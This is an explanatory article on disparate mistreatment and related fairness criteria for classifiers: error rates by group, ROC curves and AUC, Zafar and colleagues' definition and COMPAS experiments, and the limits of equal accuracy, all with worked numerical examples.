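# Disparate mistreatment: equal accuracy, equal error rates and AUC parity as fairness criteria for classifiers

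## How a classifier's errors are counted, group by group

A classifier is a rule that sorts people into two classes, using facts available before anyone knows the right answer. Courts use classifiers to estimate which defendants the police will arrest again, and hospitals use them to estimate which tumours are malignant. Every classifier makes mistakes, and it may be wrong more often about one group of people than about another, or wrong equally often about both but in a way that does more harm to one of them. Zafar and colleagues named this disparate mistreatment. A family of fairness criteria forbids it by requiring some measure of error, or of how well the classifier ranks people, to be the same in every group.

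Much of the interest in these criteria dates from a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a tool that officials in many US states use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news site ProPublica found that, among defendants whom the police did not rearrest, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, which made the tool, answered that the police rearrested people with a high-risk label at about the same rate whatever their race. Both findings were correct, as *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) reports, because the two sides divided the same errors by different totals.

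### Outcomes, scores and thresholds

Each person belongs to a group, G, and has a true outcome, Y, which is 1 for members of the positive class and 0 for everyone else. The classification, Ŷ, is the classifier's prediction of Y. The positive class is the one the classifier is meant to find, and belonging to it may be welcome or unwelcome. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives hiring as an example of a welcome positive outcome and high criminal risk as an example of an unwelcome one. A group's base rate, p, is the share of its members with Y = 1.

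In this section, the "true" outcome is whatever was recorded, whether or not the record is correct. A blood test can settle whether a patient has a disease, but the label in a hiring dataset may be only an earlier recruiter's opinion, as Makhlouf and colleagues point out.

Most classifiers start from a score that is higher for people who seem more likely to be positive, and classify anyone above a threshold as positive. The score need not come from machine learning. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, uses the example of body mass index, which is weight divided by squared height. A threshold of 30 turns the index into a crude classifier for diabetes risk. The index tends to be too high for tall people, so the classifier's errors differ between groups even though nobody put group membership into the formula.

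The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If the score is the true probability of a positive outcome and both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold should be one half, which produces the fewest errors. If a false alarm is worse than a miss, the threshold should be higher.

### Four cells and five rates

The confusion matrix is a two-by-two table that counts people by their values of Y and Ŷ. Among actual positives, those the classifier flags are true positives (TP) and those it clears are false negatives (FN). Among actual negatives, those it flags are false positives (FP) and those it clears are true negatives (TN).

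*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) counts the errors of ADNEX, a model that estimates, before surgery, the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour, a base rate of 49%. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 women for advanced surgery, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 had a benign one. It cleared the other 316, of whom 296 had a benign tumour and 20 had a malignant one. Surgeons who adopt this threshold judge it acceptable to perform up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every malignant tumour they treat properly.

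Accuracy is the share of people the classifier labels correctly, or (TP + TN) divided by the total number of people. For ADNEX it is 710 out of 894, or 79%. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unneeded operation equally. It can also make a poor classifier look good when positives are rare. *Classification* notes that a rule that always predicts "no traffic fatality" would be highly accurate for any given individual but useless for assessing risk.

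The remaining four rates each take one kind of error and divide it by one subtotal of the matrix.

The false positive rate (FPR) is FP / (FP + TN), the share of people with a negative outcome whom the classifier flags. In the notation of *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the rate for group g is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = g). It measures the risk of wrongful accusation for people such as defendants who would not have been rearrested. ADNEX flagged 164 of the 460 women with benign tumours, an FPR of 36%.

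The false negative rate (FNR) is FN / (FN + TP), the share of people with a positive outcome whom the classifier labels negative. A false negative may be a patient whose cancer goes undetected or, where "positive" means creditworthy, a borrower who is refused a loan but would have repaid it. ADNEX missed 20 of 434 malignant tumours, an FNR of just under 5%.

The false discovery rate (FDR), FP / (FP + TP), is the share of positive labels that are wrong. Of the 578 women ADNEX flagged, 28% had a benign tumour. The false omission rate (FOR), FN / (FN + TN), is the share of negative labels that are wrong. Of the 316 women ADNEX cleared, 20 (about 6%) had cancer.

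FPR and FNR are conditioned on the true outcome, which nobody knows when the classifier runs, whereas FDR and FOR are conditioned on the classification, which the doctor or judge can see. For that reason, Van Calster and colleagues consider rates conditioned on the classification more clinically relevant. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* describes FPR and FNR as closer to the viewpoint of the people being judged, and FDR and FOR as closer to the decision-maker's. The distinction is not strict, since a patient with a positive result also wants to know how often such results are wrong.

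Many works report the complements of these rates. Sensitivity, recall and true positive rate (TPR) all mean 1 − FNR. Specificity is 1 − FPR, precision or positive predictive value is 1 − FDR, and negative predictive value is 1 − FOR. Two groups have equal FNRs exactly when they have equal TPRs, and the same holds for the other pairs.

### Two groups, one table

The following invented example has two groups of 1,000 people. Half of group A is truly positive, and a fifth of group B.

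| Quantity | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | TP | 450 | 80 |
| False negatives | FN | 50 | 120 |
| False positives | FP | 150 | 80 |
| True negatives | TN | 350 | 720 |
| Base rate, p | (TP + FN) / all | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| FPR | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| FNR | FN / (FN + TP) | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| FDR | FP / (FP + TP) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
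| FOR | FN / (FN + TN) | 0.125 | 0.143 |

The classifier makes 200 mistakes in each group, so its accuracy is equal, but almost every other measure differs. People with a negative outcome are three times as likely to get a positive label in group A as in group B. People with a positive outcome are six times as likely to get a negative label in B as in A. A positive label is wrong a quarter of the time in A and half the time in B, while a negative label is about equally reliable in both. Innocent members of A have the obvious complaint if a positive label sends people to jail, and sick members of B have it if the label brings medical treatment, because most of them get none. The classifier's accuracy in B is also less impressive than it seems, because giving everyone in B a negative label would also be right 80% of the time.

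The denominators are easy to mix up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as the people wrongly predicted to have a trait, out of all those predicted to have it, which is the FDR. A reader who applied that formula to the table above would get 0.25 for A and 0.50 for B, and might conclude that innocent people in B are more likely to be falsely flagged, when they are a third as likely as those in A. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, observe that names for FDR and FOR are less settled than names for FPR and FNR. They call the first pair "conditional use error" and the second "conditional procedure error".

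Berk and colleagues also show that a difference in base rates alone can change FDR and FOR while leaving FPR and FNR the same. They imagine 1,000 women on parole, of whom 500 fail, with failure as the positive class. The classifier correctly predicts 300 of the failures and 300 of the successes, which leaves 200 false negatives and 200 false positives. All four error rates are 0.40. For the men, they double the number of failures and change nothing else, which gives 600 true positives, 400 false negatives, 200 false positives and 300 true negatives. FPR and FNR stay at 0.40, because the classifier is wrong equally often for men and women with the same outcome. But since a larger share of the men fail, a prediction of failure is correct more often and a prediction of success less often, so FDR drops to 0.25 and FOR rises to 0.57.

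### From one threshold to all of them

All five rates depend on where the threshold sits. Lowering it flags more people, so the classifier catches more of the positives and wrongly flags more of the negatives. The ROC curve traces this exchange by plotting the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves through all its values. (ROC stands for receiver operating characteristic, a name from signal processing.)

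A ROC curve can be drawn from the scores of just eight people. Four people are positive, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four are negative, with scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The threshold starts above all the scores and moves down past one score at a time.

| Threshold | Newly flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | nobody | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | positive (0.9) | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.75 | positive (0.8) | 0.50 | 0 |
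| 0.65 | negative (0.7) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 | positive (0.6) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.45 | negative (0.5) | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | negative (0.4) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | positive (0.3) | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.15 | negative (0.2) | 1 | 1 |

Each positive moves the curve up by 0.25 and each negative moves it right by 0.25. The area under the curve, or AUC, consists of four columns, one for each negative, each 0.25 wide. Their heights are 0.50, 0.75, 0.75 and 1, so the total area is 0.75.

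Counting pairs gives the same number. Four positives and four negatives make 16 pairs. The positives at 0.9 and 0.8 each outscore all four negatives, the one at 0.6 outscores three, and the one at 0.3 outscores one, so 12 of the 16 pairs are in the right order, or 0.75. The two methods agree because the height of a negative's column is the share of positives already flagged when the threshold reaches that negative, which is the share of positives who outscore that person. Averaging the heights over all the negatives gives the share of all pairs in the right order. A tie between a positive and a negative counts as half a correct pair, because the threshold passes both at once and the curve cuts diagonally across a small rectangle, with half the rectangle beneath it.

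Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, introduced radiologists to this interpretation of the AUC. They credit the underlying result to Green and Swets, who studied how well people tell a signal from noise. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the score distributions. In their example, one reader rated brain scans from 109 patients on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The 51 abnormal and 58 normal scans form 2,958 pairs of one abnormal and one normal scan. The reader rated the abnormal scan higher in 2,487 pairs and gave both scans the same rating in 310. Counting each tie as half gives 2,642, or 0.893 of all pairs. The area under the plotted curve was also 0.893.

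An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every positive scores higher than every negative. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure the errors made at a given threshold. ADNEX has an AUC of 0.91. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change its AUC, but would put even a woman at extremely high risk below the 10% threshold.

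The 2,000-person table does not determine either group's AUC, because it counts errors at only one threshold. It gives one point on each group's ROC curve: an FPR of 0.30 and a TPR of 0.90 for A, and an FPR of 0.10 and a TPR of 0.40 for B. Both points could lie on the same curve. The score might rank people equally well within each group, with the threshold falling at a different place on the curve for each, or it might rank people much less accurately in one group than in the other.

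There are at least six numbers to compare between groups, and which group appears worse off can depend on the number used. In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica relied on the FPR and FNR. Northpointe relied on the complement of the FDR and also, as Souverain and Égré (2024) recount in *Fairness Interventions in Classification*, on the AUC. It is an open question which of these numbers should be equal across groups, and the answer may be none. Narayanan, a co-author of *Fairness and Machine Learning*, argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that such measures are at best diagnostics, which can alert people to discrimination in the wider system of decisions, and that nobody should treat them as constraints to satisfy.

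## Disparate mistreatment: the original definition and experiment

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, modelled disparate mistreatment on two ideas from anti-discrimination law, disparate treatment and disparate impact. An auditor can check for either of those without knowing which decisions were correct, but needs to know this to check for disparate mistreatment, because it concerns only incorrect decisions.

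Disparate treatment means deciding differently about people who are alike in everything but their group. Let x stand for the facts about a person other than group membership, z for the group (written G above), and ŷ for the classification. A classifier avoids disparate treatment if

P(ŷ | x, z) = P(ŷ | x),

so that someone who already knows x learns nothing more about the classification from z. In practice this means leaving the group out of the formula. The law reaches further, since a lender who deliberately uses neighbourhood as a stand-in for race also commits disparate treatment, but that kind of intent is hard to detect and the equation doesn't cover it.

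A classifier avoids disparate impact if it gives the positive label to the same share of each group:

P(ŷ = 1 | z = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | z = 1).

For disparate mistreatment there are five equalities, one for each way of measuring error:

- Overall misclassification rate: P(ŷ ≠ y | z = 0) = P(ŷ ≠ y | z = 1)
- FPR: P(ŷ ≠ y | y = 0, z = 0) = P(ŷ ≠ y | y = 0, z = 1)
- FNR: P(ŷ ≠ y | y = 1, z = 0) = P(ŷ ≠ y | y = 1, z = 1)
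- FOR: P(ŷ ≠ y | ŷ = 0, z = 0) = P(ŷ ≠ y | ŷ = 0, z = 1)
- FDR: P(ŷ ≠ y | ŷ = 1, z = 0) = P(ŷ ≠ y | ŷ = 1, z = 1)

Zafar and colleagues expected users to pick the rate that matches the harm, not to equalize all five at once. Before a trial, jailing an innocent person may be worse than releasing a guilty one, so the FPR would matter most. In lending, it may be the FNR. If a positive label leads to an expensive medical treatment, the FDR may be the better choice. They noted that when base rates differ between groups, realistic classifiers cannot equalize all five.

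### Why errors rather than decisions

Suppose that more men than women carry illegal weapons, and that a police officer stops exactly the people who are armed. The officer makes no mistakes but stops more men than women, which is disparate impact. To equalise the stops, the officer would have to ignore some armed men or search some unarmed women. There is no disparate mistreatment, because all five error rates are already zero for both sexes.

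The main argument for the new criterion is that, where true outcomes are known, they can justify unequal decisions but not errors. Zafar (2019), in the doctoral thesis *Discrimination in Algorithmic Decision Making*, draws support from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 US Supreme Court case about a promotion test with unequal results across racial groups. On Zafar's reading, the unequal results were not unlawful discrimination because the test was relevant to the job. Forcing equal results in such a case could itself discriminate against qualified candidates.

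The thesis defines discrimination as a "wrongful relative disadvantage". Any false positive wrongfully disadvantages the person it affects, and the disadvantage is relative when one group has a higher rate of false positives. This reasoning is weaker than the argument against equal decisions, because a classifier might make more mistakes about one group when the available facts are less informative about its members, and calling that discrimination requires a further argument.

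The case for disparate mistreatment also depends on having true outcomes. When the only record is of past human decisions that may have been biased, Zafar and colleagues recommend disparate impact instead, giving recruiting and loan approval as examples. They also use loan approval as an example of where the false negative rate matters. These two uses are compatible if the label is a loan officer's past decision in the first and whether the borrower repaid in the second.

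### Six pedestrians and three classifiers

To distinguish the three ideas, Zafar and colleagues use a made-up example in which three classifiers decide which of six pedestrians to stop on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon. The police can see whether each person has a bulge in their clothing and whether they are near a crime scene.

| Person | Bulge | Near crime scene | Has weapon | C1 | C2 | C3 |
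|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | stop | stop |
| Male 2 | yes | no | yes | stop | stop | – |
| Male 3 | no | yes | no | stop | – | stop |
| Female 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | – | stop |
| Female 2 | yes | no | no | stop | stop | stop |
| Female 3 | no | no | yes | – | stop | – |

C1 stops anyone who shows either clue. It ignores gender, so there is no disparate treatment, but it stops all three men and only two of the women, which is disparate impact. It also misses one of the two armed women but no armed men, so the FNR is 0.5 for women and 0 for men.

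C2 stops two men and two women, which removes the disparate impact. But it stops Male 1 and not Female 1, although their clues are identical, which is disparate treatment. The people it misclassifies are all women.

C3 is the only one of the three without disparate mistreatment. In each sex it stops the one unarmed person and misses one of the two armed people, so the FPR is 1 and the FNR is 0.5 for both. It has no disparate impact either. It does have disparate treatment, because it stops Female 2 but not Male 2, even though their clues are the same.

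C3 makes the most mistakes of the three classifiers. It is wrong about four of the six people (Male 2, Male 3, Female 2 and Female 3), while C1 is wrong about three (Male 3, Female 2 and Female 3) and C2 about two (Female 1 and Female 2). A coin toss would get three wrong on average. Equal error rates don't limit the number of errors, so a classifier can meet the criterion by performing equally badly for each group.

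A fair rule can make fewer mistakes here, however. One such rule stops only people who show both clues. It stops Male 1 and Female 1, who are both armed, and misses Male 2 and Female 3. It is free of all three faults because it ignores gender, stops one person in three from each sex, and has an FPR of 0 and an FNR of 0.5 for both. It makes two mistakes, as C2 does. Its FDR and FOR are also the same for both sexes, which is possible partly because both have a base rate of two in three.

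### From a definition to a training method

A classifier usually learns by minimising a loss, a number that grows as its predictions on past cases get worse. The natural way to add fairness is to minimise the loss while requiring that the groups' error rates differ by no more than some small amount. This is hard to compute because an error rate jumps when a person crosses the boundary between the two classes and is flat everywhere else, so an optimiser has no slope to follow.

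Zafar and colleagues replaced the error rate with a smoother quantity. Let d be a person's signed distance from the boundary, positive on the side where the classifier gives a positive label, and write the true outcome y as +1 or −1. The product y·d is then positive for people the classifier gets right and negative for people it gets wrong. Now define

g = min(0, y·d).

This is zero for everyone the classifier gets right. For everyone else it is minus their distance from the boundary, so a bad mistake counts for more than a near miss. The training procedure minimises the loss while keeping the covariance between g and group membership close to zero:

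−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (z − z̄)·g ≤ c.

Here N is the number of people in the training data, z̄ is the share of them with z = 1, and a smaller c makes the constraint stricter. The method sets g to zero for people whose true label is positive when it targets the FPR, and for people whose true label is negative when it targets the FNR. Users who want both rates equal impose both constraints.

With two groups, the covariance is the difference between the groups' average values of g, multiplied by the two groups' shares of the data. The constraint therefore equalises the depth of error averaged over everyone in each group, not the number of errors. Suppose each group has 100 people, and the classifier is wrong about ten people in one group by a distance of 1 each and about one person in the other by a distance of 10. The average depth is 0.1 in both groups, so the covariance is zero, but the misclassification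 rates are 10% and 1%. Zafar acknowledges the same weakness in a related covariance measure for disparate impact. In the thesis's example, a single outlying woman brings the covariance to zero even though the classifier gives a positive label to 50% of men and 17% of women.

The constraint still isn't convex, so an optimiser can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. For a linear boundary, g is concave, not convex as the 2017 text says, because it is the lower of two straight lines, one flat and one sloping. The method still works because the constraint subtracts one group's total from the other's, and the difference between two concave functions, like the difference between two convex ones, is the sum of a convex part and a concave part. Solvers for such convex-concave programs replace the part that makes the constraint non-convex with a straight-line approximation, solve the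 easier problem, and repeat. This tends to work in practice but does not guarantee the best solution.

FDR and FOR did not fit this scheme because their denominators count the people who receive each label, and who receives each label changes whenever the boundary moves. Zafar and colleagues left both rates for future work, so the experiments cover only part of the definition.

The method's main attraction was that it uses people's group membership only during training. A court or bank could use the finished classifier without looking at anyone's race, and so avoid both disparate treatment and disparate mistreatment. At about the same time, Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed a rival method that takes an ordinary classifier and gives each group its own threshold, which requires knowing each person's group when the decision is made.

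### What happened on the COMPAS data

ProPublica's dataset covers people whom officials in Broward County, Florida, assessed with COMPAS in 2013 and 2014. Zafar and colleagues used the records of 5,278 Black and white defendants. According to these records, 52% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. The experiment tested logistic regression, a standard model that turns a weighted sum of facts into a probability, rather than the COMPAS score itself. The inputs were age, gender, race, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge. Zafar and colleagues trained the model on half of the defendants, tested it on the other half, and averaged the results over five random splits.

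Without any constraint, the model classified 66.8% of defendants correctly. Its FPR was 0.35 for Black defendants and 0.17 for white defendants, and its FNR was 0.31 and 0.61, respectively. The table shows how these gaps changed. Each gap is the rate for Black defendants minus the rate for white defendants.

| Method | Accuracy | FPR gap | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.668 | 0.18 | −0.30 |
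| Covariance constraint on FPR | 0.660 | 0.06 | −0.14 |
| Covariance constraint on FNR | 0.662 | 0.03 | −0.10 |
| Covariance constraints on both | 0.661 | 0.03 | −0.11 |
| Separate thresholds, both rates | 0.645 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The constraints removed much of both gaps and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Separate thresholds removed nearly all of both gaps but lowered accuracy by more than two points. A cruder method, which retrains the model with increasingly heavy penalties for mistakes about the worse-off group, did about as well as the covariance constraints, with an accuracy of 0.660 and gaps of 0.01 and −0.09.

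Zafar and colleagues suspected that the remaining gaps were due to the small dataset. In *Fairness Constraints*, the journal version of the work, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019) identified another possible cause. The original FPR constraint averaged errors over a whole group instead of only over its true negatives. When base rates differ, equalising that average does not equalise the FPR. Black defendants had the higher base rate, so the mistake should have left them with a higher FPR and a lower FNR than white defendants, which matches the table. With the formula corrected and 70% of the data used for training, constraining both rates left absolute gaps of only 0.02 and 0.03, at an accuracy of 0.654. Separate thresholds reached similar gaps at an accuracy of 0.632. The larger training set may also have helped reduce the gaps.

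All of these models used race as an input, so they all involved disparate treatment. Zafar also trained the corrected method without race, and the results were much weaker. Constraining the FPR alone reduced its gap to 0.06, but accuracy fell to 0.603, compared with 0.53 for simply predicting that nobody reoffends. Constraining both rates had almost no effect, leaving gaps of 0.16 and −0.28. Zafar suggests that the four remaining inputs may have been too few. The method did better on records of people whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, which had 19 inputs. It reduced both gaps to about 0.05 without using race, but accuracy dropped from 0.751 to 0.642. When the classifier could use race, accuracy was 0.726 with gaps of 0.07. Avoiding both disparate treatment and disparate mistreatment was therefore possible on some data, but with a considerable loss of accuracy.

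### When one constraint makes the other gap worse

On the COMPAS data, constraining either the false positive rate (FPR) or the false negative rate (FNR) narrowed the gaps in both between Black and white defendants. Without a constraint, the model had a higher FPR for Black defendants and a higher FNR for white defendants. Flagging fewer Black defendants lowers their FPR and raises their FNR, which narrows both gaps.

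Zafar and colleagues used artificial data to find out when this fails. They generated 10,000 people with two numerical features, half of them in the positive class, and varied how the features were distributed in each group. When one group had the higher false positive rate and the other had the higher false negative rate, as on COMPAS, constraining one of the rates reduced both gaps between the groups to about 0.01 and lowered accuracy only from 0.78 to 0.75.

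The results differed when one group was harder to classify and had more errors of both kinds. The unconstrained model had an accuracy of 0.80, an FPR gap of 0.25 and an FNR gap of 0.14. Constraining the FNR alone cut the FNR gap to 0.04 but raised the FPR gap to 0.55, because to catch more of the actual positives in the harder group, the classifier had to flag many more of its actual negatives. Constraining both rates nearly closed both gaps, but accuracy fell to 0.69.

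If one group has a higher FPR and a lower TPR than another, the two groups cannot lie on the same ROC curve, because a ROC curve never falls as FPR rises. Moving the first group's threshold cannot close both gaps, so without better information about that group, a classifier can equalize the rates only by making more mistakes about the other group.

In the 2019 rerun, which used the corrected formula on data of the same design, constraining both rates reduced accuracy from 0.81 to 0.58. The FPR rose from 0.30 to 0.80 in one group and from 0.07 to 0.85 in the other, and the FNR was then close to zero in both. The classifier made the groups' error rates nearly equal by labeling almost everyone positive.

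### Training constraints compared with adjusted thresholds

These experiments were small, and later researchers have criticised the proxy they used. In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) plotted the true gap in positive labels between two groups for a range of linear classifiers and compared it with the gap that various proxies measured. The min(0, ·) proxy followed the true gap more closely than an earlier linear proxy, which didn't change when the boundary shifted sideways. But it was still far from the true gap for most classifiers, so a model could satisfy the constraint and remain quite unfair. They argue that most of the same reasoning applies to the TPR if one looks only at true positives.

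The largest comparison of fairness methods favours thresholds. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained about 11,000 models on six datasets, most of them from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They argue that earlier studies underrated thresholds for two reasons. Many required thresholds to produce exactly equal error rates while allowing the competing method a small gap, and many gave the competing method a better underlying model.

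To correct for the second problem, they "unprocessed" every model by choosing new thresholds for each group to maximise accuracy, which shows how good the underlying scores are without the fairness constraint. They then took the most accurate model on each dataset and adjusted its thresholds to every permitted size of gap. The adjusted model matched or beat all the others, including those with fairness built into their training or their data. One of the better training methods took about ten times as long to run as the ordinary model.

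The study did not test the covariance method, and Hardt co-invented the threshold method. Still, its scale and careful like-for-like comparisons make it much stronger evidence than the 2017 experiment. Its results apply to tabular data, not to images or text, and to cases where the decision-maker may use group membership. Where law or privacy prevents that, separate thresholds are unavailable, and a training constraint may be the only option of the two. The covariance method also performed worst in those cases.

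Recent work broadly agrees, with some warnings. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested fairness methods on synthetic data designed to protect privacy and found that adjusting predictions after training was the most reliable approach, although one of the three such methods was erratic. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) found in eight evaluations that adjusting thresholds generally helped where the original gap was large. On an agricultural dataset where the shares of positive labels were already almost equal, it widened the gap from 0.009 to 0.031. The paper recommends measuring the gap before trying to fix it, and checking the result on groups large enough to give a stable estimate.

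### What other authors mean by the term

Many authors use "disparate mistreatment" more narrowly than its inventors did. Makhlouf and colleagues, *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) all list it as another name for equalized odds, which requires both FPR and FNR to be equal across groups. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) likewise applies the term whenever either rate differs between groups.

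The narrow reading has some basis in the original work. Zafar and colleagues called Hardt, Price and Srebro's criterion equivalent to their own, and their experiments measured only FPR and FNR. But their formal definition includes all five rates, and some later authors kept the wider meaning. *Toward a Fairness-Aware Scoring System for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) places equal overall misclassification under disparate mistreatment, and *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) credits Zafar and colleagues with the FOR and FDR criteria as well. *Coping with Mistreatment in Fair Algorithms* (2021) is an outlier, defining disparate mistreatment as a trade-off in which a higher TPR for one group directly means a lower TPR for another.

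Whether a classifier shows disparate mistreatment can depend on which meaning of the term we use. The classifier for groups A and B in the previous section misclassifies 20% of each group, so it shows no disparate mistreatment by overall misclassification rate but a great deal by FPR or FNR. In the parole example from Berk and colleagues, FPR and FNR are the same for men and women but FDR is not, so the classifier passes under the narrow meaning but fails one of the original five equalities. The wider meaning is closer to the 2017 definition, but anyone who uses it needs to say which rate they mean.

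None of the five equalities concerns how well a score ranks people. Researchers later added criteria such as AUC parity by analogy, since a score that often ranks one group's negatives above its positives also works badly for that group, even before anyone turns the scores into decisions.

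## Equality of accuracy

Equality of accuracy requires a classifier to be right equally often about each group:

P(Ŷ = Y | G = A) = P(Ŷ = Y | G = B).

Equality of accuracy is the first of Zafar and colleagues' five equalities, stated in terms of correct answers instead of mistakes. Berk and colleagues call it overall accuracy equality, and many computer scientists call it accuracy parity. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, a law review article on predicting crime, Mayson calls it an equal rate of correct classification and illustrates it with two groups of ten people. The algorithm is right about seven people in one group and eight in the other, so it fails the test by ten percentage points.

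### How accuracy combines two kinds of error

A group's error rate is (FN + FP) / N, where N is the number of people in the group. The missed cases are FN / N, which equals the share of the group that is positive times the share of positives the classifier misses, or p·FNR. By the same reasoning the false alarms are (1 − p)·FPR. Therefore

error = p·FNR + (1 − p)·FPR.

The overall error is a weighted average of the FNR and the FPR, and the base rate sets the weights. This explains how the invented classifier for 2,000 people could be 80% accurate in both groups:

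- Group A: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20
- Group B: 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20

Three quarters of the mistakes in group A are false alarms, while three fifths of those in group B are missed cases. Group B has seven points more missed cases and seven points fewer false alarms, so the totals match. (If B had A's FNR and FPR, its error would be 0.26, so equalized odds can conflict with equal accuracy.)

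Comparing accuracy can also misidentify which group is worse off. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) describes a model trained on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Its error rate was 8.5 percentage points (±6.9) higher for men than for women. But it missed 45% of the high-earning women and 39% of the high-earning men, although the margins on those two figures overlap. A much smaller share of the women were high earners, so missing them added little to the women's overall error rate. A woman whose employer used such a model to judge her market value would care more about the FNR than about the accuracy.

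Accuracy can hide large gaps in error rates between groups. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) tested four image classifiers on people in three skin-tone groups. For one classifier, it reports gaps of 8.1 points in accuracy, 26.0 points in TPR and 19.0 points in FPR.

### Unequal costs and rare outcomes

Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, and Berk and colleagues say that this is why few people use the criterion.

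Suppose the 2,000 people are loan applicants and "positive" means that an applicant would repay. The bank then refuses 60% of the creditworthy applicants in group B and 10% of those in group A. It also makes 150 loans to group A that end in default, and 80 to group B. Creditworthy applicants in B have a strong complaint about this classifier, and the bank's shareholders may be more worried about the defaults in A, but equal accuracy addresses neither concern.

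Rare outcomes cause a different problem. A classifier that labels everyone negative, like the rule that always predicts "no traffic fatality", has an FNR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so its error rate equals the base rate p. If two groups have the same base rate, the classifier satisfies the criterion but finds no positives in either group.

Classifiers that look useful can come close to this. Mayson describes an experiment in which Berk adjusted juvenile justice data so that the algorithm would predict violent rearrest equally often for Black and white juveniles. The algorithm then missed 98% of the violent rearrests of Black juveniles and 92% of those of white juveniles. If 5% of a group were rearrested for violence, missing 92% of those rearrests would add only 4.6 percentage points to the group's error rate.

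There are two common repairs. Cost-weighted error multiplies each kind of mistake by how harmful it is:

cost = c₁·p·FNR + c₂·(1 − p)·FPR,

where c₁ is the cost of a false negative and c₂ the cost of a false positive. Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the true negative rate, so its complement, balanced error, is (FNR + FPR) / 2. The base rate drops out, and a classifier that labels everyone negative gets 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

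| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Cost, if a default is five times as bad as a wrongful refusal | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Cost, if a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a default | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Balanced error | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Cost weighting requires someone to choose the weights, and the choice can change which group looks worse off. In a Philadelphia pilot project that Mayson describes, stakeholders judged that missing a new arrest for domestic violence was ten times worse than wrongly predicting one. Defendants might have chosen a different number. An error may also do more harm in one group than in another, for example if a refused loan does more damage to people without savings.

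Balanced accuracy doesn't require an explicit choice of error weights, but it implicitly gives the FNR and the FPR the same weight, however harmful each error is. A missed case also counts for more in a group where positives are rarer. In the table above, one missed case in group B adds 2.5 times as much to the balanced error as one in group A. This weighting is reasonable for measuring how well the classifier detects positives in each group, but it isn't obvious that a missed patient in B matters more than one in A.

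Both fixes still produce a single number, so they can hide differences in the types of error each group receives. A group with an FNR of 0.1 and an FPR of 0.3 has the same balanced accuracy as a group with an FNR of 0.3 and an FPR of 0.1.

### Where accuracy gaps come from

Chen and colleagues split each group's error into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance.

Noise is the error that even the best possible classifier would make with the available facts. Bias is error that occurs when the type of model can't represent the best rule, as when a straight line has to fit a curved pattern. Variance is error that comes from which people happened to be in the training data. The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance.

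Suppose that 70% of applicants with a certain credit history repay. The best prediction for them is "repay", which is wrong 30% of the time, and this is the noise. Now suppose that nine out of ten training samples produce a classifier that predicts "repay" and the tenth produces one that predicts "default". The average error is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.34. A larger training set could remove the extra four points, but not the other 30. (For yes-or-no predictions the exact theorem attaches weights to the noise and the variance, because a random slip sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one.)

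More training data reduces variance, a more flexible model reduces bias, and collecting more facts about each person reduces noise. Noise is irreducible only for a given set of facts, so a bank that learned more about its applicants might predict with more than 70% accuracy.

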